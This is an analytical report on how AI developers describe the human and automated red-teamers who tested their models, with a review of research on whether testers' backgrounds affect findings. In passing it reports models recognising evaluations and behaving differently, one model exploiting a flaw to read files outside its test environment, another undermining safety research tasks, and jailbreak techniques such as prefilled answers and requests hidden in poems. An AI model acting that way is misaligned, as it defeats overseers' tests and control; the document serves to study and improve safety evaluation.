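The paper is more informative about what the testers did. The testers found that early models often gave unsafe answers without noting that the content was a problem, and that adding "quirks" or odd specific requests to a prompt usually overcame a model's reluctance. Testing continued in rounds for several months. For each new version, Meta measured the share of previously successful prompts that no longer worked. This is a sensible way to check whether known problems were fixed, but it doesn't test resistance to new attacks.

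### Llama 4

Meta gave a less detailed account of Llama 4, released in April 2025, at least for its most serious risks. In its inventory entry on the Llama 4 Maverick card, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta reported "expert-designed" evaluations and red teaming for chemical and biological weapons but gave no details or quantitative results. The Institute found much the same for cyberattacks.

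In a 14.5-page card, the Institute counted about two pages on safety evaluations and one on the most serious risks. It listed no pages on external evaluations for Meta. This is weak evidence that no outsiders took part, since Meta could have included outside experts in its own red team without reporting their results separately.

### Muse Spark and HandshakeAI

In April 2026 Meta moved away from Llama. Its new model, Muse Spark, is proprietary, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), although chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said open models would follow in the same family. Around the same time, Meta promised a new kind of safety report that would explain "how we tested our models" and "where our evaluations fell short".

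Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026 and runs to more than 150 pages. It has a short section on human red teaming by an outside company, HandshakeAI, whose testers tried to get forbidden answers from several versions of the model before release. HandshakeAI reported about 149 hours of work. The section doesn't give the number of testers, their backgrounds or their pay.

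Meta is unusually clear about the limits on these testers. They couldn't see the model's private reasoning or write the beginning of its answer for it, a common way to get past a refusal. They could use other AI models for help but not automated attack methods. They had to cover sexual crimes, violent crimes, non-violent crimes, and self-harm and suicide to an agreed level before moving on to other topics.

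HandshakeAI submitted 58 attempts against Meta AI Thinking, the version of the product that reasons before it answers. In each attempt, a tester kept revising a prompt until they succeeded or gave up. HandshakeAI marked 9 attempts as successful, and Meta agreed with all 9. After Meta improved the system, the testers retried 34 approaches that had worked on earlier versions, rewriting their prompts as they went. Only 2 still worked.

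Meta gives the average time per attempt as 1.62 hours, which makes it possible to check what the total covers:

149 hours ÷ (58 + 34) attempts ≈ 1.62 hours each

The match suggests that the 149 hours cover both rounds, though Meta doesn't say so. If they do, the total leaves out some of the time spent finding those 34 attacks. Still, 149 hours is a modest search, about four weeks of work for one person.

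Meta's main worry about Muse Spark was chemical and biological weapons, where it judged that the model would be "high risk" without safeguards. Those weapons weren't among HandshakeAI's priorities, so the 149 hours of testing are better evidence about requests for help with ordinary crimes than about those weapons. In its chapter on weapons, Meta describes testing the safeguards with fixed attack templates, such as hiding a request in a poem, and says it plans to look into attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

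### The other companies in the Muse Spark report

For the weapons chapter, Meta also engaged consultants "who have decades of experience in biodefense and biosecurity", including people from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio. They helped to work out how an attack might happen, design tests and interpret the results. Meta wrote 44 tasks with Faculty and other specialists, covering the steps most likely to stop a would-be attacker, from making a chemical to avoiding the police.

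An AI model marked the answers to these tasks, using marking schemes that experts had checked. The experts couldn't agree on which mistakes should count as critical failures, so Meta left that part of the marking out of its results. Meta deserves credit for disclosing this, but it doesn't say how many experts there were, so a reader can't tell whether the disagreement was between two people or within a large panel. A separate set of consultants, whose number Meta also doesn't give, reviewed some of the tested model's answers and agreed that it could lower barriers for attackers.

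For cybersecurity, a company called Irregular tested whether the model could carry out attacks on practice systems. It ran each of 37 challenges 20 times. The model solved 19 of the 27 that needed a single skill and none of the 10 that required a complete attack. Because the model carried out the attacks, the number of people at Irregular matters much less than it does for HandshakeAI.

Readers could also mistake automated attacks for human ones. Meta tested how well Muse Spark resisted forbidden requests with a series of increasingly strong attacks. It labels two of the stages "Basic Human Strategies" and "Complex Human Strategies", after the kind of attacker each imitates. A version of Muse Spark wrote half of the basic attacks. In the last stage, an AI attacker used advice collected from experienced red-teamers and real jailbreaks. By the end of the series, the attacks had worked on 44.6%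 of the forbidden requests. People contributed a good deal to that result, but nobody attacked the model by hand in these tests.

Meta writes that Scale AI "independently evaluated" Muse Spark on FORTRESS, a benchmark of seriously harmful requests, but Scale AI's ties to Meta call that independence into question. According to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, an article on the company's change of strategy, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's Chief AI Officer the same month, and Meta lists the person in that role among the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risks. Meta doesn't mention any of this in its passage about the test.

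Scale AI's results don't appear to favour Meta. Meta's Muse Spark got a risk score of 20.3, worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (14.8) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (13.0), though better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.8). Even so, readers should know that Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI.

Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for deceptive behaviour and found that it recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta also reported this finding on the first page, although it could make the model's good behaviour in tests less convincing. Meta investigated and found evidence that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which had influenced the decision to release the model.

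### Two later Muse reports

Meta concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, that a new version of the model brought no new kinds of risk and that the existing safeguards were adequate. It published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) on 9 July. The July model release was a bigger step because it let outside developers build on the model and connect it to other tools.

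The July report repeats the April report's sentence about consultants with decades of experience in biodefence almost word for word, but omits the list of firms that followed it. It still names Faculty and SecureBio elsewhere as makers of tests, so Meta wasn't keeping their involvement secret. Meta may have just been shortening the text, since the July report refers readers to the April one for many details. Still, someone who read only the July report would learn that the consultants were experienced but not who they were.

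The July report's table of contents also lists no section on human red teaming. In April, the chapter on third-party red teaming covered Scale AI's benchmark and HandshakeAI's work. In July, it covers only the benchmark. Meta's summary of its prompt injection tests mentions "external red teamers", but the section on that work describes Gray Swan running automated attacks chosen from a collection of strong ones. People may have helped to invent those attacks, but the phrase suggests that people carried out the test by hand.

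Meta reports that the success rate of its own series of attacks fell from 25.2% on the older model to 0.5% on the new version. The older model's figure differs from the one in the April report, so the two reports shouldn't be compared directly. With so few automated attacks succeeding, a skilled person's failure to break the model would have been more informative than another automated test.

### Marking both families

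The table uses the same marks as before for six passages. Llama 4 has no row because the Institute's inventory summarises the card instead of quoting it. The table also leaves out Llama 3, the *Gemini 2.5* technical report and later Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from 13 October 2026.

| Passage | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Independence | Recruitment | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
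| Gemini 1.0, staff testers of Gemini Advanced | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, outside testers, May 2025 | Absent | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Llama 2, all red-teamers, 2023 | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Muse Spark, HandshakeAI, April 2026 | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Stated |
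| Muse Spark, weapons consultants, April 2026 | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Absent | Partly stated | Absent |
| Muse Spark 1.1, weapons consultants, July 2026 | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Llama 2 gets a partial mark for independence because employees, contract workers and vendors normally work for pay, so a reader can guess that few of the 350 people were volunteers. The outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro get no mark for expertise because the card lists the subjects they tested but not what they knew about them. HandshakeAI gets a partial mark for independence because the account of its access and topics is more detailed than most.

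In its two rows, Google described its employees at least partly on every field, but its outside testers on only one. The rows come from different kinds of document about different models, so they can't establish a pattern across all Gemini documents. If there is one, it could be because a company already has its employees' job titles and locations on file and needs nobody's permission to count them, whereas outside organisations may have asked for confidentiality.

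### Do open models come with fuller descriptions?

Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are available to download, while Gemini's are not. There are reasons to expect a developer that releases its weights to disclose more, and other reasons to expect it to disclose less.

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall or fix their copies, and anyone with the right skills can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. In the Muse Spark report, Meta explicitly leaves out tests of malicious retraining because it assumes users don't have the weights. For an open model, a reader would want to know whether any testers had tried such retraining and how good they were at it. But outsiders can examine an open model after release, so its developer may feel less need to describe the people who tested it beforehand.

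The documents don't settle whether developers disclose more about testers for open models than for closed ones. Meta gave a headcount and a list of fields for Llama 2, an open model, but few details of its weapons testing for Llama 4, which was also open. For Muse Spark, a closed model, it published the hours, the access rules and the names of several companies. Google's documents for its closed models include both the detailed account of 164 employees and the 22 words about outside testers.

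Two families are too few to tell whether releasing a model openly affects what a company discloses about its testers. Meta's change from open to closed models also came with a new laboratory, a new style of report and three more years of public attention to AI safety, any of which could explain why it disclosed more about some of its testers. Comparing Google's cards for Gemini with those for Gemma, its family of open models, might be better because the same company publishes both. But Gemma models are smaller, and Google might describe their testers briefly just because the models are less dangerous.

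## Has disclosure moved from named testers to unnamed experts?

A shift from named testers to unnamed experts describes only OpenAI's record well. OpenAI named 41 outside testers for GPT-4 in 2023 and 97 for GPT-4o in 2024, but in 2026 it attributed the private testing of its safeguards to four unnamed organisations. The other developers' early passages on testers contained no individual names to begin with. OpenAI and Meta now name more institutions than they did in 2023. The number of testers is the detail that developers have most often stopped disclosing.

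### An early and a later document from each developer

The table compares an early document from each developer with a later one. Each row covers the group of testers that the document describes most fully, excluding third-party evaluators such as UK AISI. As in the earlier tables, a field is marked "stated" only if a reader can fill it in without guessing.

| Document and group | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Independence | Recruitment | Effort |
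|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023: outside experts | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: four private organisations | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent |
| Claude, card from 2025 or earlier: bioweapons trial | Stated | Absent | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
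| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026: crop-protection exercise | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Gemini 1.0, 2023: Google employees | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025: outside testers | Absent | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Llama 2, 2023: all red-teamers | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
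| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026: weapons consultants | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The marks for the early Claude card come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), so the card itself may contain more. In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The other, which was the only one testing the model, also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic contracted the participants through two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans.

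Some of the later rows don't cover the developer's latest card. Google DeepMind's website lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, so a row from May 2025 can't show Google's current practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but Mowshowitz quotes only parts of its card, so the table uses the September card instead. Meta's July report has no section on human red teaming, so its row covers consultants who mainly helped design tests and interpret results.

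GPT-6 Astra is marked "partly stated" for independence, which was the hardest mark to decide. OpenAI says it gave the four organisations "controlled grey-box access", which let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. It also says what kind of attack it wanted and how it judged severity, but that passage doesn't mention pay or the right to publish. The GPT-4o card was marked "partly stated" for describing the tasks and access, so Astra gets the same mark. This corrects Astra's mark in the earlier table of GPT cards, where it shared a row with GPT-5.6 and was marked "absent".

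On a rough score that gives one point for "stated" and half a point for "partly stated", the early documents score 14 out of 24 and the later ones 7, so disclosure appears to have halved.

This result depends heavily on the choice of documents. If the credits for GPT-4V replace the GPT-4 report as OpenAI's early document, OpenAI's score rises from 1 to 2 instead of falling from 3 to 2. If Meta's April 2026 report replaces its July one, the account of testing by HandshakeAI gets 3.5, the same score as Llama 2. With both changes, the totals are 12 and 9.5.

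Google's two rows are also hard to compare, because the earlier one describes employees and the later one describes outsiders. Without Google, the total rises slightly, from 8 to 9. Eight rows are too few to establish a general decline, and choosing different cards could produce almost any trend.

The evidence is stronger that developers now disclose the number of testers less often. All four early documents give it, but only one of the later ones does. Using Meta's April report instead of its July one doesn't change this, since Meta didn't say how many people HandshakeAI used.

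### Names of individuals

OpenAI published testers' names in 2023 and 2024, but in its account of private testing for Astra, it does not name the organisations or anyone who worked for them.

The other three developers don't fit this pattern. In the early passages compared here, Google and Meta gave totals without naming anyone. The Institute's summary of the early Claude trial names the firms that supplied the participants but not the participants.

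OpenAI may have been unusual in naming its testers because of whom it recruited. Many of the GPT-4 testers were researchers with public reputations, who might have wanted credit for unusual work. An employee or a contractor on a two-day assignment has less reason to expect to be named. If this explanation is right, the early GPT documents are a poor guide to what was normal in 2023, and people who remember them may be generalising from one company.

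### Names of institutions

OpenAI names more outside institutions as testers than it used to. The GPT-4 card named one, the Alignment Research Center, and the GPT-4o card listed three. The Astra card names at least five that ran tests: UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan.

Which testers OpenAI names fits the kind of work they did better than the kind of organisation they are. OpenAI names the private companies Irregular and Gray Swan as well as public and non-profit evaluators. Irregular measured Astra's hacking ability with three sets of challenges, and Gray Swan used a set of 1,810 selected attacks. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the safeguards against biological misuse with BioTIER. All these tests produced scores that OpenAI could report under the tester's name. The four unnamed organisations searched for ways round the safeguards, using both people and automated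 methods, and reported what they found to OpenAI.

The difference may arise because an organisation with its own test gains from publicity, while a firm that collects working attacks on a powerful model might not want to advertise it. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic named both Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, which it had hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards.

Anthropic is sometimes less specific. It writes in its summary of the September card that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. It doesn't identify the partner there, so readers have to search the rest of the card for a likely candidate.

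Anthropic has also named public evaluators whose findings were unwelcome. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the June 2026 card includes tests by UK AISI, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The analysts accuse Anthropic of placing such results beneath a reassuring headline, but readers can still see who produced them. METR also continues to appear by name. The contents list of Mowshowitz's Fable 5.2 review includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

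Comparing only section headings can make it look as if a developer has stopped naming a tester when it hasn't. In one Claude card, Anthropic calls a section "Gray Swan Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use", and in another, apparently later, it calls the matching section "External Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use". The September 2026 card still names Gray Swan.

Meta has instead moved toward naming its testers. For Llama 2 it mentioned only "external vendors", but in April 2026 it named HandshakeAI, Irregular, Apollo Research and several others. Its July report was less specific about the weapons consultants.

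Google's documents come closest to the vague wording in the claim, because they don't name the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the early Gemini passage was about employees, so the documents don't show a change from named outside testers to unnamed ones.

### Headcounts, hours and languages

OpenAI's figures for testers became more detailed before they disappeared. It gave a headcount for GPT-4, a headcount with languages and countries for GPT-4o, and a headcount with total hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The 2026 accounts of private testing give no comparable figures. The most useful figure for effort, the total hours for GPT-5, came more than two years after GPT-4, so disclosure did not decline steadily from 2023.

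The Astra card gives the number of people who answered test questions or advised OpenAI, but not the number at the four organisations who tried to break the safeguards. OpenAI compared the model with 19 scientists on one laboratory test and 12 on another, all with PhDs. It also surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set thresholds for three new biology tests, and invited 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on future threats.

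The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour without badly damaging the model's abilities. Readers aren't told how many people searched or for how many hours, so they can't tell how hard the organisations tried.

OpenAI does disclose that one named evaluator, Apollo Research, tested Astra for three days, and that for two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model, because the testing period was too short and the model was often aware of being tested.

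In 2026, Anthropic published hours for some testing by Trajectory Labs, and Meta did the same for some testing by HandshakeAI. Puresource News, a weak source, reports that a bug bounty on Fable 5's safeguards ran for more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. It also reports further testing by "external security organizations", which it does not name.

The passages compared here mention testers' languages too rarely to show a trend. Only the GPT-4o card gives a figure. The nearest equivalent is Google's count of 24 countries for Gemini 1.0.

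### Why details might have disappeared

A developer that hires a firm may never learn how many people did the work, which could explain the missing headcounts and individual names. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes "longstanding relationships" with private organisations over several launches, so at least some of the four had probably tested its earlier models. Other developers' documents name Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and HandshakeAI but give no headcount for any of them.

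A confidentiality clause might explain why OpenAI left out the firms' names, but buying testing from firms doesn't. Anthropic gave the number of people in the crop exercise it ran with Frontier Design Group, so using a firm doesn't always keep headcounts out of a card. A good test would be cards that cover both individuals the developer recruited and people a firm supplied. If the developer counted only its own recruits, hiring through firms would be the likely cause of the missing headcounts. Developers could also say whether their contracts require firms to report headcounts and hours.

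Automated attackers may also be doing more of the testing. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of Astra took 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, compared with an earlier figure of 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. These figures don't show whether automated testing grew or shrank, because the Astra figure excludes the rest of the automated testing and the computing used by the attackers themselves. OpenAI also says its attackers have become more efficient, so fewer hours may not mean less testing.

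The wording can make it unclear who did the red-teaming. Under the heading "Automated Red-teaming for Jailbreaks", OpenAI writes that "our red-teamers" could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. These red-teamers could be employees, AI models or employees using AI models.

Published red-teaming research has mostly used automated testing since at least 2024. Manual testing accounted for 19% of the papers in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey and 17% of the works in their 2026 review. The two samples partly overlap and mainly cover published methods, so they are weak evidence about what developers do before a release.

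Automation could explain a drop in human testing hours, but not the lack of a published total. OpenAI reported 9,000 hours for GPT-5 but no comparable human total for Astra, so readers can't tell whether people did less testing or OpenAI reported less of it.

Some details may have moved to other documents. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of the Astra card a public summary of an internal report containing material that might help attackers. On its page about external testing, OpenAI says it includes summaries of outside assessments in system cards and supports assessors who publish more, after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI had already put the GPT-4V names in a separate file in 2023.

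Testing this explanation would require collecting the credits pages, the assessors' own publications and, where possible, the confidential reports. If the headcounts and hours are there, developers have moved that information out of the system cards. If even the confidential reports lack them, developers may never have collected them.

The pace of releases is another possible cause. OpenAI began recruiting the GPT-4 testers about seven months before launch. In 2026, it published the GPT-5.6 card 77 days after the GPT-5.5 card, and the Astra card 56 days after that. With so little time between releases, a developer would have good reason to reuse the same firms and paragraphs. Meta's July report looks like an example, since it refers readers to the April report for many details.

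Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason developers say so little about testers. If it were, they should describe testers more fully for major models than for small updates. But OpenAI gave only a count of four organisations for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as it had for GPT-5.6. Lack of space is an even weaker explanation, because Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long.

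Of these explanations, hiring through firms accounts for the most evidence. It fits the fact that three developers give no headcounts and that OpenAI stopped naming individuals. It would also explain why OpenAI's descriptions changed while it continued to name evaluators with their own tests. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a developer that had become less willing to describe its testers could produce similar documents. The clearest sign of reluctance would be a developer leaving out the testers' hours even though it had recorded them and had the firms' permission to publish them.

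### The blanks and the guidance

Number, independence and effort are each absent from three of the four later rows, recruitment from two, and expertise from one. Affiliation is partly stated in all four.

The number of testers and their effort are therefore the most neglected fields that guidance clearly asks for. NIST's draft recommends recording the time testers had, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for a headcount, though only for graders and comparison groups. A developer could report both in one sentence. Expertise, the only field that all five guidance texts request, is disclosed better but is fully stated in only one later row.

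The blanks for independence are less surprising, because none of the five texts contains an explicit request for developers to publish this information. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for documenting evaluations of AI systems, comes closer by covering the auditors' expertise, accreditation and training, any parts of the system they couldn't examine, and efforts to reduce conflicts of interest. OpenAI's account of the four organisations would cover some of the checklist's items on access but not the one on conflicts of interest.

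### Counting across many cards

Systematic comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this subject. The Future of Life Institute's page counts, such as the half page for Gemini 2.5 Pro, don't show whether the pages describe any testers. The Institute also compared human trials and found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic had reported a test of how much a model helped people with a dangerous task. The other six may still have described their red-teamers elsewhere.

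*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage scores to developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they promise to manage severe risks. One framework scored 10% for having outsiders repeat the tests of its safeguards. The developer had promised red teaming by its own security staff, "supplemented by external experts", without describing the experts' qualifications or methods. So developers can be vague about "external experts" in their promises as well as in their later reports. But the scores cover only promises, so they can't show what a developer disclosed about testing a particular model.

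The 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues has the largest sample, with 228 works. They looked for research papers and reports on red teaming until new searches found nothing different. Three of them then read overlapping sets of instructions and sorted the differences into thirteen categories, including testers' expertise, time limits and incentives. They recorded the range of practice in each category. For expertise, the range ran from no stated requirement to licensed professionals. They did not measure how often developers disclosed each fact about their testers.

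A direct count would need every card from each developer since 2023, along with the separate credits and later corrections. At least two people should classify each group of testers independently. They would have to read the passages, because a keyword search would soon produce errors. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that "testers" found the models communicated more clearly than earlier ones, which sounds like feedback from people trying out a product rather than from red-teamers. The work would be tedious but manageable, since Google DeepMind's list of Gemini cards, probably one of the longest, has only 28 entries.

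## Does it matter who the testers were?

Missing details about testers matter if competent teams find different faults, and research suggests that they do. The evidence is fairly good on who recognises a harmful answer and on how much of the work a few people do, but weaker on whether a tester's background makes their attacks more successful. Instructions, access and time also affect what a team finds, so two teams can get different results for reasons that have little to do with the people on them.

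### A crowd of 324 people

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early account of a red team. It describes 324 crowdworkers in the United States who attacked the company's early models. The researchers recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a platform for freelancers. Together they made 38,961 attacks.

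Only 115 of the 324 testers answered a demographic survey. About two thirds of the respondents had a college degree, twice the national share, and roughly four in five were white. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether people from different backgrounds attacked differently. Readers also can't tell whether the 115 included the people who did most of the testing.

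This matters because about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. That is more than 600 attacks each, compared with about 30 each for everyone else. One way to allow for this is to ask how many equally active testers would produce the same concentration of work. The method is to square each person's share of the attacks, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

50 × (0.8 ÷ 50)² + 250 × (0.2 ÷ 250)² ≈ 0.013

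1 ÷ 0.013 ≈ 77

So the 300 testers amount to about 77 equally active ones. This assumes that the busy 50 split their 80% of the work equally and that the other 250 split the rest equally. They didn't, so the true figure is below 77. If the work on GPT-5 was just as concentrated, its 400 testers would amount to about 100.

Some of the busiest workers may not have been the most useful. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, and some reused a single template for insults, changing a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's ability and found that some were particularly effective and others were not. Accounting for the most prolific workers and for differences in ability did not significantly change their main results about which models were harder to break, which suggests that a team with uneven output and ability can still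 rank models fairly well.

A crowd with few domain experts is less likely to find every kind of attack. The models' training data included computer code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code, and the researchers thought that more domain experts might have tried it. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. The staff knew the models better and weren't paid per conversation, so their different background is only one possible explanation, but it seems unlikely that the crowd just needed more attempts.

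### Matching testers to the people at risk

Two years later, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google (2024) tested the effect of background directly in *STAR*, a paper on a red-teaming method of the same name. They recruited 313 people in the United States, of whom 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 judged the resulting conversations, with many doing both. The work took 3,236 hours, split almost equally between attacking and judging, so the average attacker spent about seven hours attacking.

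The researchers published tables of the participants' ethnicity, gender, age, disability and religion. Of the participants, 56% were women and 24% were Black. Google disclosed far less the following year about the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some attackers had to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. About half of these attacks came from members of the group and half from outsiders. The researchers also compared judges from inside and outside the group. In the table, *p* is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two sets of people didn't really differ.

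| Comparison | Members of the group | Outsiders | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attackers who made it break the rule they were assigned | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who made it break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Only the first gap is statistically significant. Judges from the targeted group were more likely to see hate speech, particularly when the chatbot referred to the group indirectly. But attackers from the group did no better than outsiders at provoking the answers they were asked for. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overall gap between judges. Outsiders saw a broken rule in 30% of cases according to its text, but in 38% or 39% according to its tables. The tables are more plausible, since outsiders' rate for each separate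 rule was about 41%.

In STAR, each attacker received a rule to break, a group to target, a situation to imitate and a level of aggression. Such detailed instructions probably reduce the differences between people, so the attackers' backgrounds might have mattered more if they had been free to choose how to attack.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared samples of conversations from STAR, the Anthropic crowd and the DEF CON event with real conversations that users had flagged as bad. One cluster, about software and image analysis, contained 13% of the flagged conversations but only 12 of the more than 11,600 from the three red-teaming exercises. STAR's testers couldn't upload files, which explains some of the gap. Still, three quite different teams almost entirely missed a kind of problem that ordinary users ran into regularly.

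### Later tests of background and skill

The models in both studies are well out of date, and testers today face much stronger safeguards. More recent studies cover a wider range of testers, but most are small or indirect.

The clearest case that testers' personal experience matters comes from a South Korean study. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on. Each participant had 45 minutes to try to get prejudiced answers from commercial chatbots. Together they made 82 attempts, of which 52 counted as successes. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some areas wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and used this to write a scene for the chatbot to act out.

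An outsider might never have thought of that scene, but the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it doesn't show that they would have found less. Time also mattered. Most participants got nowhere at first and improved quickly after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. A brief exercise could therefore underestimate what people with relevant experience but no practice at red teaming can find.

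In medicine, the benefit of expertise again seems to lie in recognising failures. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which tested medical models, reports that human reviewers caught clinically relevant failures that automated evaluation could not reliably catch. The answers were often fluent but left out a safety step or got the priorities wrong.

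Yet developers may rarely use this kind of expertise. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported working with experts from outside computer science specifically to red-team language models, although some thought doing so would help. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, and several system cards mention biologists and chemists.

Other researchers have given backgrounds to AI attackers instead of recruiting people. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had an automated attacker rewrite its prompts as if it were a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. This raised the attack success rate by up to 144% over an existing automated method. But an AI model playing a nurse doesn't have a nurse's knowledge of what goes wrong on a ward.

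*PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports a follow-up study with 11 human testers. Those who kept editing their prompts tended to succeed more (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less (−0.68). This suggests that persistence matters more than writing many personas. With only 11 people, the evidence is weak, and testers who were already doing well may have had more reason to keep editing.

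*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides the best evidence against the importance of expertise. It compares attacks assembled with expert guidance to attacks assembled at random from a pool of components. Expert guidance raised the success rate against every model that was vulnerable at all. But the expert-guided attacks did best where the random ones also did well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten combinations of model and type of harm. The researchers conclude that expert guidance amplified known weaknesses and did not reveal new ones.

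If that holds generally, a developer could find where its model is weak without experts, and would need them mainly to learn how bad the weakness is. However, the comparison used average success rates for broad types of harm, so an expert who found a new problem within one type would barely change the average. The ten combinations also came from only two vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini.

### The same attacker with different instructions

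Two teams can get different results even if their attackers are identical, as Feffer and colleagues showed in their 2026 experiment on instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people, including those from the Anthropic crowd and the South Korean study, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version, and another AI model judged the answers.

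Instruction length had the clearest effect. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions and 19.2% with long ones, but only 14.9% with instructions of medium length. They succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). These three features came with the original texts and weren't assigned at random, so something else about the texts could explain the differences.

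The researchers did control which harm the instructions named. On average, naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31). A low success rate could therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the instructions steered attackers towards the harms the model handles best.

A full description of the testers in a system card therefore isn't enough. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions the attackers were given, and suggest that developers who can't publish the exact wording at least describe its main features. The study can't show whether instructions matter more than people, because it held the attackers' expertise fixed. Experienced testers might ignore poor instructions, or they might follow them more faithfully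 than an AI model would. Testing this would require giving the same instructions to several human teams with different backgrounds.

### What two groups of testers found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 at first appears to be a real-life example of two teams getting different results. Both UK AISI and the four unnamed private organisations searched for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The private organisations also reported findings, and OpenAI says it mitigated all of these findings before launch.

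The two groups worked under different conditions, and OpenAI reports different things about them, so the card doesn't show that the government institute was better at testing or more willing to report bad news.

| | Four private organisations | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the product's behaviour, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | The monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels and the exact wording of the policies |
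| Time | More than a month from 3 June 2026 | Several rounds, with no dates or total |
| What counted as success | Forbidden answers to several test requests, marked separately for biology and cybersecurity | Not given |
| What OpenAI reports | It had mitigated every finding before launch | Universal jailbreaks in every round, with more expected |

Seeing the exact policies could have made UK AISI's search easier. OpenAI was also changing the safeguards throughout, so the two groups may have attacked different versions. A group that focused on cybersecurity would probably find more in that area than one that split its time between cybersecurity and biology.

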